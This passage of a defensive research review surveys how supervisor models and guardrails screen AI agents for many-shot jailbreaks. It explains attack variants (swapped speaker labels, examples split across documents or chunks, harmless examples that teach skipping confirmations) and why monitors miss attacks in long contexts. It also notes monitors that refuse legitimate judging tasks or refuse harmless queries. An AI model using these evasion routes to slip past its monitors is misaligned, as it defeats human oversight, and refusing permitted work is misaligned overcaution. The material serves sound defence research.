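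Later studies of other defences use better methods that a new experiment could borrow. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six guardrails on the same agent, so that any difference in results came from the guardrail. It found a consistent trade-off between protection, usability and efficiency. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that checks both the prompt and the answer. Many attacks never reached the second check, so the study tested that check separately, on attacks that had passed the first check and produced unsafe answers.

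### What a sound test would measure

A direct test must use real many-shot prompts, each sent as a single input, and keep the worker agent and prompts the same in every condition so that only the supervisor changes. Five kinds of input, each run with the supervisor off and on, would cover the main questions.

| Final task | Examples before it | What the runs show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | How often the worker refuses unaided |
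| Harmful | Many harmful | The strength of the attack, and how much of it the supervisor stops |
| Harmful | Harmless, same total length | Whether length alone weakens the worker or the supervisor |
| Ordinary | None | The supervisor's effect on everyday work |
| Ordinary | Many harmless | False alarms on long prompts that only look like an attack |

The last row matters because legitimate users also give agents many examples, such as labelled invoices, and a supervisor that reacts to repetition might block them.

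Runs without the supervisor are essential because worker agents differ widely in how often attacks succeed against them. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed with the supervisor on. If 75 succeed without it, the supervisor has prevented 65, but if only 12 do, it has prevented two and may not be worth having. Jailbreak attacks can also succeed much more often than plain harmful requests. In the experiments by Mia and colleagues, an undefended agent using Qwen3.5-4B complied with 3.67% of plain harmful requests, while compliance averaged 34% across nine jailbreak attacks on an undefended agent.

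The tester should increase the number of examples in steps, for instance from 4 to 16, 64, 256 and on towards the limit of the context window, and record the attack success rate and the supervisor's unsafe recall at each step. These measurements would show whether longer attacks are easier or harder to catch. In separate runs, the tester should place the examples in a document that the agent fetches or spread them over several turns, and report the results for each method separately.

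Harm should be judged from the record of executed tool calls, not from the supervisor's own messages. Nöther and colleagues scored 100 sessions and found that a rule-based check of the tool calls agreed with human judges 98% of the time, while a language model judge agreed 80% of the time. The model often disagreed because it missed attacks that had succeeded in a slightly different form. Checking only the final answer would also be insufficient, since Mia and colleagues found that an agent's planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even when a defence had filtered the final response. The record should therefore also include the time of each block, so that a block after the action counts as a failure.

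The number of attacks limits how low a success rate the test can establish. If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. With 30 attacks, it could be nearly 10%. An attacker who can retry automatically would find a weakness of either size, so the test should also include an attacker who sees when an attack is blocked and tries again.

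## Screening the prompt before the agent acts

A supervisor placed between the incoming text and the worker agent can stop a plain many-shot attack before the worker reads any of the examples. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) divides defences at this stage into input guards, which block harmful prompts, and input modification, which changes a prompt before passing it on.

A supervisor can screen many-shot prompts by recognising the repeated dialogue, judging the final request separately from the examples, labelling the whole input as safe or unsafe, or changing the text. Of the defences described below, only changing the text has a published score from a test on many-shot attacks alone. The case for the others depends on results with other attacks and on inference.

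### Recognising the repeated dialogue

Few legitimate messages contain two hundred alternating turns between a user and an assistant. An ordinary program can find speaker labels at the start of lines, count how often they alternate within one message, and flag any message whose count is far above normal for that agent. This check doesn't need a language model, so the examples have no model to influence at this stage. Anil and colleagues anticipated this kind of monitoring, so they tested altered versions of their attack.

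*enclawed* (2026) describes a gateway for personal AI assistants that searches untrusted text, including retrieved documents and tool output, for lines that begin with "system:", "assistant:" or one of three similar labels. It puts a marker in front of each line so that the worker model should read it as quoted text instead of a new turn. The gateway doesn't count the labels, so two hundred quoted examples would still reach the worker agent, and it is an open question whether the markers would weaken the pattern they set.

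Counting turns also flags harmless prompts. A support team might ask an agent to summarise a month of chat logs, which have the same structure as the attack. It is therefore better to use a high count to trigger a closer check than to block the prompt automatically.

### Judging the final request apart from the examples

The supervisor finds where the examples end, extracts the last request and judges it without the examples. A many-shot prompt puts everything into one message, so the supervisor has to find this boundary itself, whereas in a real conversation the software records which message came last. If the supervisor misplaces the boundary, some of the examples stay in the text it judges. When the request refers to earlier text, another model can rewrite it as a self-contained question, but that model has to read the examples to do so.

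One of the 2024 experiments by Anil and colleagues supports judging the final request separately from the examples that precede it. The final requests all concerned deception, while the examples came from other harmful categories. Examples drawn from all the other categories worked as well as examples about deception, but examples drawn only from discrimination failed. The subject of the examples is therefore a poor guide to what the attacker wants. A supervisor that guards only against deception would find nothing to flag in those examples, but it could still catch the final request.

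This operation fails when there is no single request to cut out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered the pieces of a request through harmless text and had the model reassemble them. These were not many-shot attacks, but an attacker could combine the two methods.

### Labelling the whole input

A guardrail model can label the input without anyone first identifying its parts. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes PromptGuard 2, a guardrail model in Meta's open-source security system for agents. Its two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, are both small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

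The first version of PromptGuard covered a wide range of attempts to redirect a model and raised too many false alarms. PromptGuard 2 detects only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as phrases that cancel earlier instructions, requests to play a character without rules, and text that imitates the special formatting of a model's internal prompt. A many-shot prompt might match this list if it copies the official turn markers, but one written as plain questions and answers may contain no suspicious phrase.

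Meta tested the models on a private set of jailbreaks from sources it had not used in training. At a threshold where 1% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm, the larger model caught 97.5% of the English attacks, the smaller one 88.7%, and the first version 21.2%. These scores are for jailbreaks as a group.

Chennabasappa and colleagues also replayed recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain injected instructions. Scanning every user message and tool result with PromptGuard 2 reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%. All the attacks used the same style of injection, and the researchers warn that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against more varied ones. The results contrast with the agent test by Mia and colleagues, where a defence called Prompt Guard rejected every harmless request. The two tests may have used different versions or thresholds,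 so developers should measure the false alarm rate on their own agent's traffic.

Long prompts are a particular problem for models like PromptGuard 2, which belongs to the BERT family of small language models. Meta's speed figures are for inputs of 512 tokens, which is also a common limit for that family. The usual way to handle longer text is to cut it into pieces and scan each one. A 70,000-token prompt makes 137 pieces. If it contains 256 examples, each piece holds about two of them, so the model never processes the full run of examples at once.

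Splitting a prompt into pieces also causes more false alarms. If each harmless piece has a 1% chance of being flagged, and the errors are independent, a harmless document of 137 pieces has a 75% chance of causing at least one false alarm. The developer can raise the threshold for flagging a piece, but the model then misses more attacks. A guardrail model with a longer context window can read everything at once, though it tends to catch a smaller share of attacks as the text grows.

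### Adding refusals or warnings

A supervisor can also leave the attacker's text in place and add its own. In 2024, Anil and colleagues tested two such additions on attacks that placed 205 harmful examples before a request about deception. Without a defence, 61% of the attacks succeeded. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the success rate only to 54%, while adding warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. Results were similar for shorter attacks.

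The additions differed in position as well as content. The refusals came only at the start, while some of the warning text came after the final question. In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, a refusal helped far more after the final question than at the start of the context. The 2024 test therefore does not show whether warnings work better than refusals or whether either works better at the end of the prompt.

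According to the paper, the 2% figure measures the effect of the added warnings, although Anthropic's plain-language account presents it as an example of methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt". No supervisor had to recognise the attack first. If one did, the attacks it missed would raise the success rate. Suppose a supervisor recognises 90% of many-shot prompts and adds warnings only to those. The attack success rate would then be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 61%, or 7.9%, and most of the successes would come from prompts that the supervisor missed.

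Adding warnings to every prompt avoids this problem, but legitimate users' prompts then carry them too. Anil and colleagues left measuring any loss of usefulness to future work, so their test doesn't show whether the warned model refuses more harmless requests or learns less from legitimate examples. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), a survey, describes the effect of safety prompts as highly sensitive to exact wording, so the result may also not carry over to other warnings.

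In an agent, a warning at the end of the first prompt doesn't stay at the end, because the software adds each tool call and result after it. If position matters as much as the Chen experiment suggests, the supervisor would have to repeat the warning after each new piece of untrusted text. Nobody has published a test of this on many-shot attacks against agents.

### Dividing the work among several models

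Some designs give each part of the analysis to a different agent. Cai, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *AegisLLM*, use four:

1. The orchestrator reads the query and decides whether it touches on a forbidden subject.
2. If it doesn't, the responder writes an answer.
3. The evaluator reads the query and the answer together. If it finds the answer unsafe, it returns the case to the orchestrator with that finding.
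4. The deflector handles queries that the orchestrator considers unsafe, with a refusal or an uninformative reply.

In the paper's example, a user asks for ways to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The orchestrator passes the question as harmless, and the responder describes the stages of an attack in detail. The evaluator then catches something that the query alone did not reveal, so the user receives a refusal. The example also shows how strict the settings were, since many people would consider both the question and the answer harmless.

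Each agent works from written instructions and a few worked examples, which an optimisation program revises after testing the agent on labelled queries. A developer could therefore add many-shot prompts to the labelled set and tune the agents against them without retraining any model. Cai and colleagues report a 51% improvement over the undefended model on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, with fewer refusals of harmless prompts than comparable methods. The benchmark result covers jailbreaks in general and doesn't isolate many-shot prompts.

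All four agents may run on the same model. This is a weakness because examples that steer the responder could also steer the orchestrator and evaluator if they read the full prompt. Using different models would reduce this risk, as would showing the evaluator only the final request and the answer.

*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) adds a memory of past attacks to prompt screening. The system records the model's internal activations at the end of a prompt, compares them with stored activations from known attacks and harmless prompts, and provisionally labels the prompt according to the closer match. One agent then drafts a trial response, a second checks whether answering or refusing was right, and the system stores the outcome.

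The first step may be weak against many-shot prompts. Chen and colleagues found that activations moved into the region of harmless prompts as the number of examples rose, so the comparison could mislabel an attack as harmless until the memory holds similar attacks. The trial response gives the system a second chance to detect the attack. How well the whole system works is unclear because the paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 98%, while its introduction gives an average of 85% across five models and six attacks.

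### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The largest published tests of screening come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They use a language model to generate examples of both, then train two classifiers on those examples.

The input classifier receives the whole dialogue inside a template, with instructions to check whether any turn contains or requests forbidden information. One harmful request among hundreds of harmless turns should therefore be enough to trigger it, and the instructions explicitly include requests buried in harmless text. The template also presents the dialogue as material to judge. The output classifier scores the answer token by token as the model generates it, and stops generation if the score passes a threshold.

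Sharma and colleagues state that the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. This is plausible because a many-shot prompt weakens the model's refusal without hiding what the attacker wants. The final request and the answer can both be openly harmful, and a separate classifier has no refusal behaviour for the examples to weaken.

For their first test, they invited outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all such questions, but the prototype refused too many ordinary requests for practical use. On a sample of the participants' prompts, most of the improvement came from the input classifier, which cut the success rate from 14% against the safety-trained model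 alone to 2%. With both classifiers, the rate was 0.5%.

None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't say how many participants tried it. The most successful participants often reworded harmful questions until they looked innocent, which can also get past a supervisor that judges only the final request.

In a second test, the researchers tried improved classifiers on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, built with techniques kept out of the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. The wider collection of attacks drew partly on the 2024 many-shot paper, but the published result pools all techniques, so it doesn't include a separate detection rate for many-shot prompts.

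In the earlier system, the output classifier read the answer without the question, and attackers exploited this by having the model use harmless words in place of the names of chemicals. In the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, each time together with the prompt. Substitutions are easier to recognise alongside the text that set them up.

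Later versions work in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks everything, and a more accurate one checks only what the first flags as suspicious. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the worker model's internal activations as input.

The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The last column is calculated from the first system's rate.

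| System | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities found | Expected at the first system's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 10.6 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.7 |

All three later systems did better than the first, but the vulnerability counts are small. Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, testers would find two or fewer vulnerabilities about a fifth of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the two-stage test used different questions and payments. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Nobody found one in the paid tests of the final version.

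These results do not measure many-shot attacks separately either. When comparing classifiers on stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues cut the data to 20,000 tokens, while the longest attacks in the 2024 paper reached nearly 70,000.

Applying either system to an agent would take more work. The classifiers cover weapons information, so a developer worried about deleted files or leaked mail would need a different constitution. Timing also matters more for an agent. A software fault in the prototype let outside attackers receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A complete tool call can be shorter than that, so the supervisor should hold each call until the check finishes.

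### Where screening breaks down

Changing the format defeats a supervisor that looks for particular labels. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, and replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult test, these changes shifted the starting point of the power law but hardly affected its slope, and if anything made the attack more effective. Over successive examples, the model's internal representations of the new labels came to resemble those of the real ones. Ackerman and Panickssery found that varying randomly chosen labels within a prompt worked about as well as keeping them the same, so searching for any one repeated label would also fail.

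The best defence against changed speaker labels is to rely on features that don't depend on them. A language model can detect alternating requests and replies whatever the labels are. Changing the labels also doesn't alter the meaning of the final request or the worker agent's answer, so checks on these still apply. A supervisor could treat familiar labels as an early warning and use the other checks to decide whether to block the prompt.

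Examples that are harmless in themselves are harder to screen. The insult test used ordinary questions, so a filter for dangerous subjects would not have flagged them. With an agent, the examples might show an assistant deleting old files without asking for confirmation. Each deletion could be legitimate, yet together they might teach the worker agent to skip a confirmation that its developer requires. A general guardrail model would be unlikely to flag any of them. Blocking prompts based on structure alone would catch this one, but also many legitimate ones.

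Here the supervisor needs the developer's rules for this agent, such as a rule that every deletion requires confirmation. It can then check the final request and the proposed action against those rules, whatever the examples contain. Warning text is another option, since it doesn't depend on detecting harmful content. However, the 2024 test of warnings used harmful examples, so it doesn't show that warnings work here.

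Screening the first prompt still misses text that enters later, such as a web page that the agent fetches ten steps later. LlamaFirewall and the *enclawed* gateway also check tool output, and LlamaFirewall drops a page from the context if PromptGuard flags it.

Scanning each new text still misses some attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested prompt-shield, an input scanner that relies on fixed text patterns, and found that it caught none of the attacks in one set. The paper concludes that input checks are inherently limited against subtle indirect injection and recommends adding output checks. A language model might do better than this simple scanner. But the tests covered injected instructions, and a document made up of examples, with no instruction to find, could be at least as hard to flag.

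An attacker could also spread the examples across several documents. If twenty documents contain ten examples each, a supervisor that scans one document at a time never reads more than ten examples at once, while the worker agent accumulates two hundred in its context. The supervisor can address this by screening the whole accumulated context again whenever new text arrives, but it then has to read an input as long as the worker agent's.

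## Why supervisors miss more in long texts

A supervisor that rereads the worker agent's whole context whenever new text arrives may soon have to judge tens of thousands of words. Developers train and test guardrail models mostly on short texts, and *LongGuard* found that these models miss far more unsafe content as the text around it grows. Most of the evidence concerns single unsafe passages in harmless text, but the study also tests guardrail models directly on many-shot jailbreaks.

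### How the test works

The researchers collected short passages, already labelled "safe" or "unsafe", from 17 public safety benchmarks. They surrounded each passage with harmless text from English Wikipedia to make versions from 256 to 32,768 words long, then had each guardrail model label the whole text. The correct label was always that of the original passage. To keep the filler harmless, they first ran several guardrail models over it and threw out any piece that at least one flagged.

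A longer text gives the model more words to process. It also dilutes the unsafe passage, which makes up a smaller share of the whole. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a control text of the same length that consists only of the unsafe passage, repeated.

### Results for 15 configurations

The study covered 13 guardrail models, two of which have both a strict and a loose setting, making 15 configurations. Between the shortest and the longest texts, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points, while safe recall, the share of harmless texts that a guardrail correctly passes, changed by an average of only 1.3 points. The table shows six of the 15 configurations.

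| Guardrail | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
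| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

On short texts, WildGuard-7B looks slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. On the longest texts, WildGuard caught about one unsafe text in a thousand, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught more than two-thirds. A developer who compared the two only on short texts would not see this reversal.

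Average safe recall stayed steady because two opposite trends offset each other. As the texts grew longer, 11 of the 15 configurations passed more harmless texts because they became more likely to call any text safe. At the greatest length, ShieldGemma passed every text, harmful or not. The other four configurations passed fewer harmless texts, mainly because they often stopped producing a readable verdict. The researchers counted every unreadable output as wrong, whether the text was harmful or harmless, and 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable at the greatest length. Part of WildGuard's collapse therefore depends on how the surrounding software handles a missing verdict. Software that blocked every text without a clear verdict would miss fewer attacks but also block more harmless texts.

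An agent's context rarely looks like Wikipedia text, so the researchers repeated the test on six of the guardrails with other kinds of filler. Unsafe recall fell by 41 points with real chat logs, 35 with source code and 33 with Chinese text.

### Dilution or length?

Average unsafe recall fell from 76% to 25% when harmless filler lengthened the text, and from 85% to 68% in the control, where the unsafe passage repeats instead. Length alone therefore lowered recall by about 18 points, and length and dilution together lowered it by about 51, so dilution accounts for roughly two-thirds of the loss. This split is approximate because repetition also gives the model many copies of the evidence, which real texts seldom do.

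Guardrails also caught unsafe passages more often at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle, and the difference grew from 7 points in 256-word prompts to 31 points in 16,384-word prompts.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in much shorter texts. The researchers attached harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful questions, as a system does when it looks up material before answering. They tested three Llama Guard models and two general GPT-oss models prompted to act as guardrails. The passages changed the verdict on 11% of the questions on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guardrails judged answers instead of questions, 8% of verdicts changed.

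In that study, one added passage had most of the effect, and raising the number to ten added little. She and her colleagues conclude that length itself is probably not the main cause, which agrees with the LongGuard control. But if dilution were the cause, the effect should also grow with each added passage, and for most of their models it hardly did. Their texts may have been too short to show dilution, since ten passages of the minimum size come to less than 2,000 words.

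The two studies' results also conflict for filler about the same subject as the harmful text. This filler made most guardrails less stable in the tests by She and colleagues, but raised unsafe recall by 2 to 4 points in LongGuard. Nobody has yet explained the difference.

### From attention to verdict

LongGuard traces dilution through three steps inside six of the guardrails. The first step is attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives to the other tokens in its input when it processes each token. The weights add up to 1, so the more weight the filler gets, the less is left for the unsafe passage.

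Suppose a guardrail gives each word of a 100-word unsafe passage ten times the weight of a filler word. The passage gets 87% of the attention in a 256-word text but 3% in a 32,768-word text, even though the weights are the same. The researchers measured a smaller fall. As the text grew 128-fold, attention to the unsafe passage at the point where the model gives its verdict fell by a factor of three to five, so the guardrails partly compensated. In the control, attention to the unsafe text rose.

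The second step is the decision score. Before answering, the model assigns one score to the word "unsafe" and another to "safe", and the higher score determines the verdict. On unsafe samples, the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six guardrails as the filler grew. In the third step, the verdict changes to "safe" once that lead drops below zero. A moderate loss of attention can therefore cause a large loss of recall. For example, the model still catches an unsafe sample if the lead falls from 2 to 1, but misses it if the lead falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

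The three measurements rose and fell together across models and lengths, even after the researchers controlled for length. Because this is only a correlation, they also tested the effect of hiding parts of the text. On texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guardrails caught 47.8% of unsafe samples. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage, recall rose to 70.2%. When they kept the same amount of filler instead, it dropped to 24.0%, and those detections are probably mostly false alarms because the text no longer contained anything unsafe. Shortening a text therefore helps only if the unsafe passage remains.

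Models calculate attention in many parallel units called heads. In each guardrail, the top 5% of heads carried between 28% and 52% of the attention to the unsafe passage. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had no benefit. The top heads account for only part of the 22-point gain from hiding the filler.

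*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports a purer case of dilution. The Google DeepMind team built probes that read Gemini's internal activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A standard probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a 50-token request scores +5 per token and every other token scores −1, the average is +2 in a 100-token prompt but about −1 in a 10,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the same request in the longer prompt.

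This simple probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts full of code. A more elaborate probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of those in long prompts.

If a probe takes the highest token score instead of the average, harmless text can't lower the result. But a longer text has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a version that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

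### What this predicts for many-shot prompts

A many-shot prompt whose examples are all openly harmful resembles the LongGuard control. The unsafe share stays high however many examples the attacker adds, so a guardrail should keep most of its recall. If the examples are mostly harmless and only the final request is dangerous, the prompt resembles the diluted case, since a 20-word request after 26,000 words of examples makes up less than 0.1% of the text. Such prompts are a concern because Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples could weaken refusals as much as harmful ones, at least when the prompt also told the model to drop its restrictions.

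This is inferred from tests on single passages, but LongGuard's results on two kinds of long attack allow a partial check. The many-shot set has 320 prompts in which harmful example dialogues precede a harmful request. The other set, based on an attack called NINJA, has 960 prompts that hide one harmful instruction in harmless text. Both sets use the same 80 harmful goals.

| Guardrail | One hidden instruction (average 4,558 words) | Many-shot prompt (average 26,278 words) |
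|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 60.3% | 75.0% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 35.2% | 75.6% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 53.5% | 80.6% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 75.7% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 72.7% | 10.6% |
| Average | 65.0% | 73.6% |

The many-shot prompts were almost six times as long as the prompts with hidden instructions, yet five of the six guardrails caught more of them. This is the expected result if dilution causes the misses, whereas length alone would have made the many-shot prompts harder to catch. The exception, YuFeng-XGuard, failed for a different reason. The other five caught an average of 63% of the hidden instructions and 86% of the many-shot prompts.

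Average recall on the many-shot prompts still fell with length, from 93% at about 4,000 words to 39% at about 64,000. Qwen3Guard caught all 320 attacks and PolyGuard missed only one, so the other four supervisors must have caught, on average, only about one in ten of the longest prompts.

The control shows no sign of such a collapse, although its longest texts were half that length. The researchers suggest that context window limits may explain part of the control's smaller decline, and those limits would matter more at 64,000 words. In any case, a guardrail may miss the attack even when the examples are openly harmful.

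This test did not include the diluted form of many-shot jailbreaking, which combines harmless examples with one harmful request. The hidden-instruction results are the nearest substitute, but a many-shot prompt differs in putting its request at the end, where guardrails usually do better. That advantage may not hold in longer prompts, because recall for unsafe passages at the end of a prompt fell from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768.

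### Reading in chunks and sharpening attention

LongGuard proposes two remedies that need no retraining. The first, chunked detection, splits the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs the guardrail on each one, and flags the whole text if any chunk looks unsafe. A 100-word passage that makes up 0.3% of a long document then makes up most of a 128-word chunk. Like the probe that uses the highest-scoring window, this method prevents harmless text elsewhere from cancelling the evidence.

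The other remedy, attention-head sharpening, keeps the text whole. It adjusts the heads that focus most on unsafe passages so that the tokens they already weight most heavily get an even larger share of attention. In the earlier example, each unsafe word had ten times the weight of a filler word. A typical setting squares this ratio to 100, which raises the passage's share of attention in the longest text from 3% to 23%. The method works without locating the unsafe passage first, because the heads already give it more weight. Unlike chunking, which works with any guardrail, sharpening requires access to the model's internals, so a developer can't apply it to a model that is only available through an API.

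No single setting was best at every length, so the researchers added a routing table that chooses the chunk size or the amount of sharpening based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or an answer. The guardrail first checks the whole text as usual, and if it labels the text unsafe, that verdict stands.

The average score over five test sets rose from 61.8 to 83.6 out of 100 with chunking and to 74.3 with sharpening. The paper reports these gains as 22% and 13%, which are differences in points. Three of the sets use F1, a score that combines unsafe recall with the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and two use recall alone.

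Chunking mostly helped the weaker guardrails. It added about 40 points for each of the two Nemotron models and 1.8 for Qwen3Guard, while PolyGuard lost 0.1. Chunking also takes more computation and raises more false alarms on long harmless texts.

On the many-shot set, all six guardrails reached 100% recall with chunking, compared with an average of 79.8% with sharpening. This is the strongest published result for a guardrail on many-shot attacks, but the set contains only prompts full of openly harmful examples. Almost any chunk of such a prompt contains something to flag, so a guardrail may flag the prompt without detecting the final request. Because the set contains no harmless prompts, the test didn't measure how many legitimate long prompts the same settings would block.

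### What chunks leave out

Chunking assumes that at least one chunk is unsafe by itself. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) describes how this can fail when related evidence is split so that no chunk contains enough of it to look unsafe. The worker model still reads the whole prompt and puts the pieces together.

A many-shot prompt is dangerous partly because of its repetition, but a 128-word chunk may hold less than one full example. A supervisor reading in chunks can still flag examples that are openly dangerous. If each example instead shows only a legitimate-looking action, such as an unconfirmed deletion, no chunk contains anything to flag. A final request that depends on those examples would look equally innocent in its own chunk.

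*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested a clear example of this kind of spread-out evidence, although it was not a many-shot attack. An agent that may not transfer $9,500 makes three payments of $3,100, with harmless messages in between. Each payment looks normal, and only the total reveals the violation. A supervisor that reads in chunks would have to carry information from one chunk to the next to notice it.

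Overlapping chunks would help when a boundary cuts a harmful sentence in two, but not when the evidence lies thousands of words apart. The full reading in the LongGuard design offers some protection because it comes before the chunking, but it becomes unreliable as the text grows. For many-shot prompts, a simple program that counts alternating turns can supply some of the missing information, because it covers the whole prompt without dilution.

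### Larger general models

Developers can also use a general-purpose model as a supervisor by giving it written instructions. These models are usually larger than guardrail models and can accept much longer texts. Kramár and colleagues tested three of them on the same cyberattack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of the short attacks and 6% of the very long ones, so length did not appear to make it miss more. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the very long ones.

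Stronger models had more trouble detecting harmful actions by an agent. *Classifier Context Rot*, a project from the Anthropic Fellows programme, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on transcripts in which a coding agent disables a firewall. When the harmful actions came after 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work, the models missed them 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

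Monitors again missed the most attacks when the harmful part was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 tokens before the harmful part and 100,000 after it, a model without extended reasoning detected only 5% of the attacks. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning detected many more. Reminders after each tool call helped the monitors find obvious attacks, but not subtle ones.

The difference between these two studies may come from how well the harmful part blends in with the surrounding text. A plain request for a cyberattack stands out more in a million tokens of code than one bad command does among thousands of ordinary ones. If so, a general model might do well on a many-shot prompt that ends in an openly harmful request, and worse on one that asks for an action the agent performs every day. Neither study tested many-shot prompts, so this is a guess.

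Long texts can also make a supervisor too suspicious. Yang and colleagues had seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rate how suspicious bank-transfer transcripts were on a scale of 1 to 5. Beyond 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful and harmless transcripts almost the same average score. The researchers attribute this largely to "paranoia", meaning high scores for harmless transcripts.

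Most of the guardrails in LongGuard instead drifted towards calling everything safe. The filler may be the reason, since an encyclopedia article contains little that looks suspicious, while a long record of emails and payments contains many odd details. In the same study, a two-stage monitor that first extracted the relevant facts and then judged only those kept the scores well apart in most tests.

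A developer can't predict any of this from results on short texts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results indicated the drop. The average across all seven declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern. Developers therefore need to test the exact model they plan to use, at the lengths their agent will reach.

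### When the supervisor reads the examples

Dilution means that the supervisor fails to notice the evidence. The examples in a many-shot prompt may also influence the supervisor's own behaviour, as they are meant to influence the worker agent's.

LongGuard provides direct evidence that this can happen. Of the 320 many-shot prompts, YuFeng-XGuard caught 34, labelled four safe and produced no readable verdict for the other 282 (88%). The paper describes these outputs as "hijacked by the in-context demonstrations". Length is an unlikely explanation, since only 0.2% of the model's outputs were unreadable on texts of 32,768 words with harmless filler.

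The results with the two remedies fit this account. Sharpening left the full run of examples in place and raised YuFeng-XGuard's recall only to 32%. Chunking, which gave the model very little of the pattern at a time, raised recall to 100%.

YuFeng-XGuard's failure is also consistent with in-context learning. The examples in a many-shot prompt show an assistant answering questions, not a supervisor giving verdicts, so they should pull a supervisor towards writing an answer more than towards the word "safe". The attack gets through if the software treats a missing verdict as permission, but this supervisor would have stopped 316 of the 320 prompts if the software blocked them whenever the verdict was missing.

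Supervisors can also fail to give a verdict because they refuse the task. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the split payments, it refused every time on transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help launder money. The software also needs a rule for refusals, such as sending the transcript to another model or a person.

No published study appears to have tested whether many-shot prompts can sway a large general model that acts as a supervisor. In-context learning gives reason to expect some effect, because these models are good at following patterns and the supervisor reads the same examples as the worker agent. The effect may be weaker than on the worker, because the supervisor has a different task and Anil and colleagues found that examples from one narrow category did not carry over to requests of another kind. Five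 of the six guardrails in LongGuard caught at least three-quarters of the many-shot prompts, so exposure to the examples doesn't disable every supervisor.

A developer can reduce the risk by limiting what the supervisor reads. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies models that approve or reject the tool calls of security-testing agents, and compares several ways of choosing what these judges read. A judge that receives only the rules and the proposed call sees almost no text that an attacker controls. Adding the earlier tool results gives it more evidence, but an attacker may have written some of them. In a many-shot attack, a judge with no history can't be swayed by the examples, but it also can't tell that a routine-looking deletion follows two hundred others that skipped the required confirmation.

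## Following the conversation and the agent's actions

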